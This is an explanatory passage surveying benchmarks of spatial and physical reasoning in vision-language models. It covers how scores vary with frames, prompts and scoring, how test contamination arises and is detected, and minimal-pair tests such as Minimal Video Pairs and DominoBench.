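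*ReWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild 3D scenes in code, compared a human's ratings of physical details with those of an AI grader. On a scale from 0 to 4, the two gave exactly the same rating for 65.5% of 232 details. The averages were 3.80 and 3.66, so most ratings must have been at or near the top, which makes agreement likely even if the graders can't tell good details from bad ones. The human could also look at evidence that the AI grader had collected, so the two ratings were not fully independent.

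Annotators sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. ReVSI has no counting questions about shoes because it is unclear whether a pair is one object or two, and more annotators would not settle that.

### VSI-Bench scores since 2024

People scored 79.2% on VSI-Bench. In the original evaluation, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.4%, and GPT-4o scored 34.0%. Later papers, such as *GeoRecall* (2026), still reprint these figures. In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured 55.0% for GPT-5, and ReVSI reports 60.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are now more than a year old.

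Small models fine-tuned for spatial questions get the highest scores. *Render to Reason* (2026) reports 75.3% for a version of Qwen3-VL that receives 128 views of each room, and *DK-VLM* (2026) reports 74.3%. Their order reverses on ReVSI, where the first scores 54.5% and the second 58.3%. In *SpatialSpeak* (2026), replacing a standard training set with a larger one raised one method's score from 63.3% to 73.0%.

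People and models have very different strengths, which can't be seen by comparing a model's average of 75.3% with the human average of 79.2%. People scored between 94% and 100% on counting, relative distance, relative direction, route planning and appearance order, so to average 79.2% overall they must have scored around 45% to 55% on the three measurement tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B averages 68% on those three tasks, well above people, but only 51% on relative distance, relative direction and route planning. A model could therefore match the human average while being much worse at working out where things are. It may also do well on measurement partly because it has learned the usual length of objects such as sofas.

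### How the same model gets different scores

*DK-VLM* reports a VSI-Bench score of 29.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Cai and colleagues report 37.4%. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) collected 405 published scores and used the median for 25 of them because the published values conflicted. Many papers also copy scores for competing models from other sources. *GeoReader* (2026) notes that the results it took from other papers were obtained under those papers' settings.

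One such setting is the number of frames. Models usually receive frames spaced evenly through the video, and an object that the question mentions may not be in any of them. ReVSI worked out how many VSI-Bench questions a viewer could still answer:

| Task | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Relative direction | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Relative distance | 55% | 80% | 92% |
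| Appearance order | 37% | 63% | 79% |

Yang and colleagues found that the number of frames made little difference to scores, most likely because the models of 2024 gained little from the extra frames. More frames do not always help newer models either. In ReVSI's results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 43.7% on VSI-Bench's counting questions with 32 frames, but 36.8% with four frames per second, which amounts to far more frames for a video of normal length.

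Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded and how the material is arranged. Cai and colleagues ran SITE with its original prompt, which asks for a direct answer, and with their own, which asks the model to reason step by step, using the same scoring rule for both. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 36.5% to 32.0%, while GPT-5 hardly changed, from 61.9% to 61.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most models slightly on OmniSpatial, but on VSI-Bench it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average by about four points. On the 400 questions that people had answered, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.8% when the video came before the question, 46.3% when it came after, and 50.9% when the researchers included the video twice.

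A prompt can also lead to correct answers that the marking program rejects. VSI-Bench asked open models for "a single word or phrase", and some replied "three", which the program could not reliably read as a number. Limits on reply length can lower scores too. xAI's Grok-4 scored 19.4% on the SpatialViz benchmark, below the chance level of 25%. It tended to reason at great length, and Cai and colleagues marked replies longer than 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) as wrong.

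Most models give somewhat different answers each time they are asked the same question, so the score depends on how researchers combine the runs. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by four points, but taking the most common of five step-by-step answers cut the loss to 1.1 points.

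Unlike a majority vote, choosing a model's best run requires knowing the correct answers. A program that guesses at random on 400 four-option questions scores about 25%, even with a majority vote over five runs. Reporting the best of the five complete runs raises its score to about 27.5%. Counting a question as correct if any of the five runs got it right raises it to 76%, close to the human score on VSI-Bench.

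## Contamination: test material that models may have seen in training

Even a carefully scored test can mislead if the model has already trained on it. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Take the VSI-Bench apartment from the previous section and the question of how far the kettle is from the suitcase. A model could have met this material in four ways:

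- **Leaked item:** it trained on the video, the question and the answer, 1.8 m.
- **Reused footage:** it trained on the same video with a caption or a different question.
- **Shared room:** it trained on another video of the apartment, or on the 3D scan.
- **Same templates:** it trained on other apartments, with questions written by the same program.

A model trained on a leaked test item can recall the answer without using the image. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on two general image benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA. After three passes through MMStar, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99.0% on a sample of MMStar questions, up from 62.0%. A single exposure may not raise the score. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 51.8% after one pass through RealWorldQA mixed with about 665,000 other training examples, against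 52.1% without the leak.

Seeing a benchmark's footage in training helps a model less than seeing its questions and answers. Learning how many bookshelves an apartment has doesn't help a model answer a question about the kettle, although a caption that lists objects as they appear would answer a question about their order. Footage seen in training is a bigger problem for prediction tests, because a model trained on the complete video has seen how it ends. Benchmarks also reuse each other's material. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Video-Index* that a tenth of items in video benchmarks use a video from another benchmark, and that PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 questions.

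A model that has trained on a room used in a benchmark could use the room's size and layout to answer any question about it, but only if it recognises the room in a new video. There is little evidence on whether this happens. *GeoLatent* (2026), which trains a model on spatial questions, reports that 14 of the 4,607 questions in the ViewSpatial benchmark came from rooms also in its training data. Removing them lowered the score from 43.20% to 43.04%, but so few questions could hardly have lowered it further. If the score is a plain average, these figures imply that the model got 13 of the 14 right, far above its usual rate. It may have remembered the rooms, or the questions may have been easy.

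*BhopalMLS* (2026) found no score inflation from overlap with training areas in a different task, labelling objects in outdoor laser scans. Models scored 0.33 percentage points higher on 180 test scenes outside the training area than on 306 that overlapped it. The two groups came largely from different survey routes, which could hide a small inflation.

Models can score much higher after training on new questions that follow a benchmark's templates, even without seeing any of the test questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 new questions about rooms outside the benchmark. Training on them raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement seems to have come from patterns in the questions and answers.

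Shortcuts are patterns in the benchmark that any model can exploit, while contamination depends on what a particular model trained on. A high blind score (the score without the image or video) can come from either. *TempCore* (2025) compared a text-only model with a version that had also trained on video, and gave neither of them any usable frames. The video-trained version scored 13.3 points higher on LongVideoBench. It may have seen the questions in training, or it may just have become better at multiple choice.

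### Scanned rooms in training and test sets

Yang and colleagues took VSI-Bench's videos from the validation splits of ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes. A split is a part of a collection set aside for one purpose, such as training or testing. Nearly half of the 590,667 questions in VSI-590K, the training set that *Cambrian-S* (2025) introduced, come from the training splits of the same three collections. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) and *Spa3R* (2026) also report using only the training splits.

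Training and test splits can contain the same room, because people often scan a room more than once. *ARKitScenes* (2021) lists 5,047 scans of 1,661 places in its own collection and 1,513 scans of 707 places in ScanNet. Dividing the scans at random would put many rooms in both splits. ScanNet's split avoids this. *RevealBelief* (2026) groups the scans by physical space, with 565 spaces for training and 142 others for validation, for a total of 707.

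There are still several ways for a test room to get into the training data:

- ScanNet and ScanNet++ have some rooms in common, according to *Open-Vocabulary Online Semantic Mapping for SLAM* (2024). A room in one collection's training split could therefore be in the other's validation split, although the recordings are years apart and look quite different.
- Other benchmarks use the same scans. *SpaCE-10* (2025) draws on validation and test scans from all three collections, so a developer who trains on its questions may be training on VSI-Bench rooms. When *ChronoReplay* (2026) combined several sources, its developers had to withhold 243 ScanNet scenes to keep training and testing apart.
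- Some benchmarks don't identify the room. *GeoLatent* could not check SPAR-Bench for shared rooms for this reason.
- Some vision-language models, including the one in *Thinking in Streams* (2026), have a component that estimates 3D geometry. *SpatialArena* (2026) found that most of the 3D geometry models it tested had trained on ScanNet++ without showing that its test scenes were excluded. A developer who reuses such a model could bring in test rooms even with clean fine-tuning data.

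Rooms from the same collection also share features such as the type of building, the camera and the way annotators draw boxes. In *Cambrian-S*, training on 57,816 questions about ARKitScenes raised the VSI-Bench score from 28.5% to 51.0%. Training on a similar number of questions about Aria Digital Twin, a collection that VSI-Bench does not use, raised it to 41.0%. Familiarity with the collection may explain the ten-point difference, but ARKitScenes also supplied more videos, 2,899 compared with 183 from Aria Digital Twin.

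The advantage can be larger when the training questions also come from the same generator as the test questions. In *From Flatland to Space*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same generator to make SPAR-Bench and a training set of seven million questions. Their model scored 66.65% on a small version of SPAR-Bench, close to the human score of 67.27%, while the best other model scored 39.40%. They say in one place that the test questions come from the validation set and in another that they come from the test set.

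### Detecting contamination from outside

Outsiders can check whether a benchmark overlaps with a model's training data only if the developer discloses that data. *MVEB* (2026), a video benchmark, reports the overlap for models with published training data and marks it as not available for the rest. When the training data is undisclosed, researchers have to infer contamination from how the model behaves.

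Park and colleagues did this by altering the test images. For each item, they picked one of the wrong options at random and used an image generator to make it the right one, for example by changing a speed limit sign from 35 to 45. The question and the general composition of the picture stayed the same. They then removed images that no longer had a clear answer, which left 495 of MMStar's 1,500 items. A model that has memorised the original answer should now get the item wrong. The scores are in per cent:

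| Model | Passes through the test in training | Original items | Altered items | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | One | 41.8 | 33.3 | −8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Three | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | One | 89.9 | 60.4 | −29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

The clean models improved because the altered items were easier, in part since the generator tended to make the important detail larger. A lower score on easier items is a strong warning sign of contamination. With pairs of real photographs, which were about equally hard, the clean LLaVA model gained only 0.3 points, so a small chance difference could have made it look contaminated. All three clean models in the main experiments passed, but three are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

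The method also flagged the LLaVA model that had seen RealWorldQA once, although the leak had not raised its score. It flagged the model because of a 1.8-point drop, or eight questions out of 440. A drop does not prove a leak, because a model that relies on a shortcut may also fail when the picture changes.

Another approach is to compare items published before and after a model's training cutoff. Suppose a model scores 70% on the older items and 60% on the newer ones. The older items may have leaked into its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. If a second model whose training ended before either set appeared also scores ten points lower on the newer items, they are probably harder. This comparison requires reliable training dates, and new questions about old footage do not count as new material.

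False alarms are a serious problem for some other methods. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested four methods, including on cases where a leak was implausible. One method looks for test images that closely resemble an image in a large public collection. It flagged none of 2,000 paintings and about 0.9% of the images in a clean medical benchmark, but 4.2% of those in the SLAKE-En benchmark. With a less discriminating image encoder, it flagged 19.8% of SLAKE-En. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter version and found similar views of different patients and at most one possible duplicate. The same mistake could easily happen with photos of physical scenes, such as two different offices with the same desks and carpet.

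A second method tests whether a model finds the published order of the questions unusually probable. Xu and colleagues compared that order with 10,000 random ones and calculated

p = (1 + k) / 10,001

where k is the number of random orders that the model found at least as probable. A small p suggests that the model has seen the file. One model appeared to recognise the PathVQA benchmark in this way, but so did BLIP-2, an older model with no medical training. The likely reason is that PathVQA groups questions about the same microscope slide, which makes its order partly predictable. A video benchmark that lists all the questions about one room together could have the same problem. The remaining two methods also flagged BLIP-2, and Xu and colleagues advise against relying on either of them alone.

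None of these detection studies used a benchmark designed for physical scenes, so it is unknown how much contamination inflates scores on such benchmarks. RealWorldQA comes closest to being one, since it includes questions such as which of two vehicles is nearer.

### An unpublished test of relative motion

Researchers can rule out leaked items by using a test that has never been online. For *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues used 21 multiple-choice questions on relative motion that physicists at the University of Trento had written for their students. They gave each question 30 times to each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and January 2026, before the questions were public. They coded all 1,890 responses for whether the model described the picture correctly, whether its physics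 was right, and whether its answer followed from its reasoning. Two coders agreed on 538 of 540 decisions in a trial, and one person then coded the rest.

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 88.6%. GPT-5.2 averaged 73.3% with reasoning off and about 85% with it on, while 267 students averaged 61.5%. The models therefore did not need to have seen the questions to do well. Most of their errors came from misreading the pictures. For example, when asked how fast a drone appears to move to someone on a boat, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off applied the correct physics but misjudged the direction of flight, and it answered wrongly all 30 times. About 84% of the students got that question right.

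Tufino and colleagues' questions use diagrams, many of them hand-drawn, rather than natural scenes, so the results may not carry over to photographs and video. The questions also cover standard physics, and the models may have trained on similar textbook problems. There are only 21 questions, so each is worth almost five percentage points, no matter how often the researchers repeat it. The study did not include a matched set of published questions, so it can't show how much a leak would have raised the scores.

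### Defences and their limits

Developers can filter their own training data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) removes a training example only if both its image and its text closely match a test item, because datasets often share images or question forms for good reasons. This filter catches leaked items but deliberately keeps reused footage with new questions and new questions from the same templates. It also can't remove anything the underlying language model learned earlier.

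Benchmark designers can withhold the answers, as Chow and colleagues do for PhysBench. But people find those questions easy, so a developer could pay annotators to produce a good answer key. Released videos are also useful for training without any answers, because a video encoder can learn by predicting hidden parts of a video. If a test clip includes the outcome, the encoder can learn that too. For prediction tests, designers can reduce this risk by releasing only the opening of each clip.

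Designers can regenerate the scenes in a simulated benchmark, such as *DominoBench*, by changing the random seeds, the numbers that determine each scene's layout. Answers memorised from the old scenes then no longer help, but the new scenes share the generator's regularities, which a model may already have learned. Designers also have to check that the new scenes are as difficult as the old ones before comparing scores. Scanned rooms can't be renewed in this way, because new questions about the same scans still concern rooms the model may have seen in training.

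A private test server can keep the videos secret as well as the answers. This works best for models that the organisers can run themselves. If a model is available only through a company's service, they have to send the company the test items and trust it not to train on them. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers discovered the faulty answers in STI-Bench and VSI-Bench because they could inspect the items. Designers can compromise by publishing most of a benchmark and holding back the rest, as *IntPhys 2* does with its held-out split.

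Dated releases, such as those of the continuously updated *MMBench-Live* (2026), give researchers items newer than a model's training data. Each release prevents contamination only for models trained before it came out, so designers have to keep producing new ones. New items may also contain old material. *RoboGaze* (2026) generated all its own robot videos and published none before testing, but took the starting images and instructions from public datasets. It argues that recognising the starting scene might help a model describe what the robot is trying to do, but not judge whether the attempt went wrong.

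## What models score on near-identical scenes with different answers

If a model does badly when it gets only the questions, without the images or video, it needs to see the scenes, but its score does not show how it uses what it sees. If most of the kitchen clips in a test show someone opening something, a model could answer "opening" whenever it recognises a kitchen. It would do badly without the video, even though it never followed the movement.

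A minimal pair is two nearly identical scenes with the same question but different correct answers. It prevents a model from getting both answers right by relying only on the setting, the question and the answer options. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) pairs a clip of someone handling a rice cooker with the same clip played backwards, so that opening becomes closing. The kitchen, question and options are the same both times, so a model that relies only on these will give the same answer twice and be right once.

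Researchers therefore count pairs instead of items. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. With 100 yes/no pairs, or 200 items, different ways of answering give these scores:

| How the model answers | Items correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" every time | 50% | 0 |
| By the setting, which both scenes share | 50% | 0 |
| By flipping a coin for each item | about 50% | about 25 |
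| Correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors | about 75% | about 56 |

A pair accuracy well below 25% is therefore informative in itself, because it means that the model keeps repeating its answers. When there are two options, two identical answers always make one right and one wrong, so

pair accuracy = item accuracy − ½ × share of pairs with identical answers

A model that gets 75% of items right can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 50% to 75%. Its pair accuracy is 50% if all its errors come from giving both scenes in a pair the same answer, and 75% if it never does this and instead swaps the two answers in a quarter of the pairs. With three options per question, a model that guesses gets only one pair in nine right on average.

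Kim and colleagues make the same argument in terms of how strongly a model prefers one answer. The part of the preference that comes from what the clips share is m, and the part that comes from their difference is d. The preference for "opening" is then m + d for the forward clip and m − d for the reversed one, and the model answers "opening" when the total is positive. It gets both clips right only if d is larger than the absolute value of m. If the kitchen contributes 3 and the movement of the lid contributes 1, the totals are 4 and 2, so the model answers "opening" both times, because the movement affects its preference too little to change the answer.

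Pairing controls only for features that the two scenes share. If a designer makes one video by editing the other, traces of the editing may reveal the answer. General appearance could do the same in the PhysVista pairs that combined a real clip with a generated one. Pair scoring also penalises occasional errors heavily, since a model that is right 90% of the time with independent errors gets both answers right in only 81% of pairs. IntPhys 2 is stricter still because it uses groups of four videos.

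### Minimal Video Pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents Minimal Video Pairs, the best-known video benchmark of this kind. It has about 55,000 multiple-choice items and draws on nine existing sources, including first-person footage, robot recordings and clips from intuitive physics tests. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* ranks models on a smaller version with about 5,000 items and describes the video pairing as automatic.

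In 2025, the best open model got both items right in 40.2% of pairs, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. If a model's errors on the two items were independent, it would reach 40.2% by getting about 63% of single items right, so reporting item accuracy would have made the gap to people look smaller.

Scores have risen since then, at least for small open models. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues tested open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, giving each 32 frames per video. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 41.8% of pairs and PLM-8B solved 49.0%. Two of the team's own models, built on language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each solved 58.1%. The team did not test the leading closed models, which may do better.

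Kim and colleagues had trained their models on a very similar task. About 6% of the training examples were questions about clips that a program had reversed, mirrored, sped up, cut short or otherwise altered, with the answers balanced so that the scene alone did not predict them. Some showed simulated events in possible and impossible versions, and Minimal Video Pairs also includes clips from intuitive physics tests. This is a legitimate way to teach a model to attend to change, but it means the 58.1% score is weaker evidence of general physical understanding, because a model can learn to recognise reversed motion without learning why a cup falls.

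Training on the altered clips did affect how the models answered. Kim and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version on captions and ordinary questions only, and 89% of its answers to questions about speed stayed the same when the timing of the clip changed. Adding the altered clips to the training data raised the average over twelve video scores, including Minimal Video Pairs, from 61.5 to 66.0.

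Small classifiers trained on a video encoder's output have achieved much higher pair scores. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they solved up to 95.0% of pairs in a subset about plausibility, but these classifiers learned this one task from labelled examples.

### A bias towards "the same"

Piaget also studied conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a taller glass does not change how much water there is. The correct answer to every standard conservation task is "the same", so a model that always gives that answer gets full marks. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, made 192 videos of such tasks with coins, straws, playdough and liquids. They then filmed 192 matching videos, with the same objects and setting, in which the quantity does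 change.

Of 112 models tested on frames from these videos, 82 solved fewer than 10% of the pairs. Each question had three options, so guessing would get both questions in a pair right about 11% of the time. Six people answered a sample of 864 questions and got 98% of them right.

Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, with a correlation of −0.51. One would expect this if the models differed mainly in how often they answer "the same". Suppose a model gives that answer 60% of the time, whatever the video shows, and splits the rest equally between the other two options. It will be right on 60% of the videos where the quantity is conserved and 20% of those where it is not. Most of the models were close to this pattern, scoring 40% to 80% when the quantity was conserved and 10% to 40% when it was not. An average over conservation tasks alone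 would have made many of them look fairly competent.

The videos show everyday objects and large, visible changes, and people find the questions easy, so difficult physics can't account for the low scores. But the models all date from before March 2026, and newer ones may be less biased.

### Chain reactions that depend on one quantity

*DominoBench*, published in November 2026, uses pairs to test prediction. Each item is a still, side-view drawing of a scene on a visible grid. A person labelled A is about to push a ball, which will set off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as ramps leading to a pit or a row of dominoes. Each mechanism can kill one person, and the model has to predict who dies. The prompt includes the rule that any moving solid object kills a person it touches, along with the strength of gravity, the densities of the materials and the speed of the push.

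A physics simulator computes what happens in a scene. A search program then looks for a second version of the scene in which one quantity differs by one to three grid steps and exactly one person's fate changes. For lengths, a grid step is a quarter of a square. The full set has 427 pairs, or 854 items.

In one pair, the chain ends with a small wooden ball dropping into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw. Spikes under that arm hang over a person labelled C, and the other arm carries a stone counterweight. The arm goes down if the ball's turning effect, its mass times its distance from the pivot, exceeds the empty seesaw's resistance. The ball's turning effect is 0.47 × 4.35, or about 2.0. When the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the resistance is about 1.85, so the arm goes down and C dies. When it is 1.50 squares wide, the seesaw does not tip and C survives. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the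 opposite outcome in both cases.

Each pair had to pass several checks:

1. Without the push, nothing moves noticeably or touches anyone.
2. The push starts the chain, which reaches at least three mechanisms in both twins.
3. Everyone's fate stays the same when the simulation uses finer time steps, 10% more or less friction, or slightly bouncier objects.
4. A short, idealised calculation gives the same outcome as the simulator for both twins.

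The third check matters most for interpreting the scores. Some Physion clips were too finely balanced to predict. DominoBench's outcomes are also close to a tipping point, but they stay the same when the physics changes slightly. The benchmark also leaves out 73 of the original 500 pairs, in which an object killed someone in the simulation but didn't touch the figure in the drawing.

Models can receive four levels of help, each in a fresh query. At the lowest level, they get only the rules and the question. The second adds a general reminder to consider quantities, and the third identifies the deciding step, such as whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight. The highest level includes the calculation with its numbers. In the seesaw example, the model then only has to multiply 0.47 by 4.35, compare the result with 1.85 and work out the rest of the chain. A text-only mode replaces the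 drawing with a description and exact coordinates.

The scores below are percentages for a selection of models on the full set. The deciding person is the one whose fate differs between the twins. A model that always gives the same answer for both twins is right about this person in exactly half of the items. To solve a pair, a model must get everyone's fate right in both twins.

| Model | Deciding person, unaided | Deciding person, with calculation | Pairs solved, unaided | Pairs solved, with calculation |
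|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60 | 85 | 16 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59 | 82 | 16 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57 | 86 | 15 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53 | 78 | 5 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 54 | 4 | 8 |

*DominoBench* correctly concludes that no model predicts these scenes reliably without help, but the two GPT-6 models do well above guessing. By the formula for pairs, a model that is right about the deciding person in 75% of items must be right about that person in both scenes for at least half of the pairs. The GPT-6 models solved only about 40% of pairs because they also had to be right about everyone else.

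The four Claude models gave the same answer to both scenes in 50% to 69% of pairs, even though the small difference between the scenes changed the correct answer. They were also overconfident. In roughly two thirds to three quarters of items, they put the deciding person's probability of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, but only 59% to 63% of these predictions were correct.

### What the hints reveal

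Three Claude models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, answered a subset of 124 items at every level of help. Without help, they were right about the deciding person in 57% to 59% of items. Pointing to the deciding step raised Sonnet 5.5's score from 58% to 73%, but raised Opus 5.5's by only six points and Haiku 5.5's by two. With the calculation written out, the three models scored 82% to 91%. On the full set, writing out the calculation raised the four Claude models' scores from 57–61% to 82–86%.

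Giving the same three models exact coordinates as text instead of the drawing made little difference. They scored 60% to 64% unaided, and the gain over the drawing is within the noise, since Opus 5.5's unaided score with the drawings rose from 59% to 67% in a second run. In Physion, by contrast, some networks did much better with true positions than with video. *DominoBench* infers from its result that misreading the picture explains few of the errors. This is reasonable but not certain, because a long list of coordinates has difficulties of its own. A model might fail on the drawing because it misjudges a length, and on the text because it loses track of where things are.

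The gain from the written-out calculation also has more than one explanation, since a model that improves may have needed the hint for the rule, the numbers to put into it or the decision to calculate at all. Some of the numbers come from the simulation and do not appear in the drawing, so part of the improvement comes from new information. *DominoBench* did not measure how well models estimate such numbers on their own.

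The results for each mechanism show more than the averages. These are the scores for the deciding person on the full set, in per cent, unaided and then with the calculation:

| Mechanism | What decides the person's fate | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | where the ball lands after a drop | 82 → 98 | 89 → 94 |
| Pit | whether the ball clears the gap | 70 → 93 | 74 → 92 |
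| Pendulum | how far a hanging ball swings when struck | 51 → 68 | 67 → 60 |
| Recess | whether a notch in the rolling ball passes over the person's head | 57 → 94 | 93 → 95 |
| Seesaw | whether the ball outweighs the counterweight | 61 → 99 | 67 → 98 |
| Dominoes | whether a falling domino reaches the next one, or the person | 49 → 78 | 52 → 60 |
| Jump | whether the ball gets over a wall, and where it lands | 70 → 72 | 91 → 74 |

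GPT-6.1-Sol gained little overall because the hint made it worse on two mechanisms. Its score on jumps fell from 91% to 74%, and GPT-6-Astra's fell from 93% to 72%. The hint for jumps has several branches, depending on whether the ball clears the wall or hits it, and the GPT-6 models may already have been using a better method. Without a hint, GPT-6.1-Sol also scored 93% on predicting the notch, which requires working out how far the ball has turned. So on at least some mechanisms, it seems to find and compute the quantity that decides the outcome without being told what it is.

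This affects the benchmark's overall ranking. Its summary score, DominoScore, converts accuracy a on each mechanism into skill above guessing, 2a − 1, with negative values set to zero. It then takes a weighted geometric mean of these values, so failing at one mechanism lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. The main ranking uses the results with the calculation written out for the model. GPT-5.6-Sol comes first with 67 points and GPT-6.1-Sol has 40, but without that help GPT-5.6-Sol scores 11 and GPT-6.1-Sol still scores 40. The unaided ranking is more relevant to whether a model can predict what will happen in a scene, since usually nobody will supply the calculation.

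### Why failure near a tipping point can mislead

These scenes are difficult by design, because each pair straddles a threshold and the obvious prediction about the chain reaction is right for only one scene. People make mistakes near thresholds too, as they did with Battaglia and colleagues' delicately balanced towers. *DominoBench* has no human scores, so we can't tell whether 61% is poor compared with how people would do on the same drawings. People would probably do well on many items with a pencil and plenty of time, but they might not do much better than the models if they judged at a glance.

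A still image also leaves out information. The prompt gives the speed of the push, from which a model can in principle calculate the ball's speed when it reaches the first ledge. Later speeds are harder to calculate because they depend on landings and collisions. For the notched ball, the benchmark's own calculation relies on a margin of error that comes from running the simulator. So even a careful solver would probably get some items wrong without help.

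Missing information cannot explain all the failures, though. A domino knocks over the next one only if the gap is shorter than the domino is tall. Both lengths are visible on the grid, and the answer doesn't depend on speed. Yet the GPT and Claude models tested on the full set scored 49% to 55% on these pairs unaided, which is close to chance. They may not have learned the rule, or they may have predicted by default that a row of dominoes always falls. Either would be a real but narrow failure of physical prediction.

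Results for the other people in the scenes give some idea of how the models do away from the tipping point. The four Claude models were right about these people 85% to 90% of the time. Based on the number of people and deaths in the full set, answering "survives" for every one of them would be right about 77% of the time, so the Claude models did only about 8 to 13 percentage points better.

These results don't show how the models would do in ordinary scenes, where most outcomes are far from a threshold, as when a plate sits in the middle of a table rather than half off it. The generator could make twins that differ by ten or twenty steps instead of one to three, which would test this directly. If accuracy rose quickly with the size of the difference, the models' grasp of the physics would be rough but useful, whereas if it stayed near 50%, the problem would be much more basic. The scenes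 are also two-dimensional line drawings, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do on photographs, where depth and hidden objects matter.

### Choosing what to measure next

Pairs can also test whether a model can identify what information it still needs. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the result of one measurement and a question about a new trial. It can answer at once or pay for another measurement.

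The sliding task shows how the pairs work. A block gets a push with a fixed impulse J and slides a distance

d = J² / (2μgm²)

where μ is the friction coefficient, g is the acceleration due to gravity and m is the mass. The prompt gives two possible masses and two possible friction values. Suppose that J is 2 N·s, the mass is 1 or 2 kg and the friction coefficient is 0.1 or 0.3. The question is whether the block will pass a mark at 0.34 m. If the first measurement shows low friction, the block slides either 2.04 m or 0.51 m. It passes the mark in both cases, so the model should answer without measuring anything else. If the measurement shows high friction, the distance is 0.68 m or 0.17 m, and the model needs to measure the mass. The question, options and prices are the same in both versions. Only the picture of the measurement differs.

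Saha and colleagues built 288 such pairs from sliding, bouncing and spring tasks and gave them to six open models. When the models answered directly, they repeated their choice in 95.1% to 100% of pairs, and no model got both choices right in more than 0.3% of pairs. The best accuracy on single decisions was 49.5%. A model that always stopped to answer would have scored 50%, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the repeated choices. The results were similar when the picture stayed the same and the position of the mark changed.

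Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning first lowered the repetition rate to between 70.8% and 93.8%, but hardly improved their choices. The best pair score was 5.9%, and two of the models varied their choices more but chose worse. Some of the apparent changes were invalid replies or replies that the marking program misread.

Some models seemed to choose whatever the picture was about. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B needed more information and chose to measure a single property, it picked the one whose value was already known 83.5% of the time. In a smaller comparison that included all its measurements of this kind, it picked that property 79.9% of the time with the picture and 51.1% without it. Removing the picture also removes the evidence, so the comparison does not show which part of the picture led to that choice.

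These results are weak evidence about choosing experiments as a separate skill, because the models also failed at earlier steps. A model that cannot work out a friction value from a ruler reading has no basis for deciding whether to measure the mass. Saha and colleagues had planned to require 75% accuracy from Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the prompt gave every physical property as a number, but no model reached that level, and most scored 50% or less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could usually read the ruler, with 83.7% of readings within 5% of the true value, but it picked the right one of two possible property values only 53.5% of the time.

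The response limit also caused some failures. Direct answers were limited to 16 tokens, and Pixtral often ran out of space partway through a derivation. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Giving the measurements as text improved the choices of four models by 9 to 14 percentage points, which suggests that difficulty reading the picture caused some of their errors.

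## Whether scores hold when the scenes change

Researchers can replace all the scenes in a test, keep the task, and give the new version to the same models without further training. The scores may stay about the same while the ranking of the models changes, or the reverse. If model A falls from 90% to 60% and model B from 70% to 45%, both scores have dropped, but A still ranks first. A company choosing between the two could still use the old test to pick the better one, but a company that needs 90% accuracy could not rely on the old scores.

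The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

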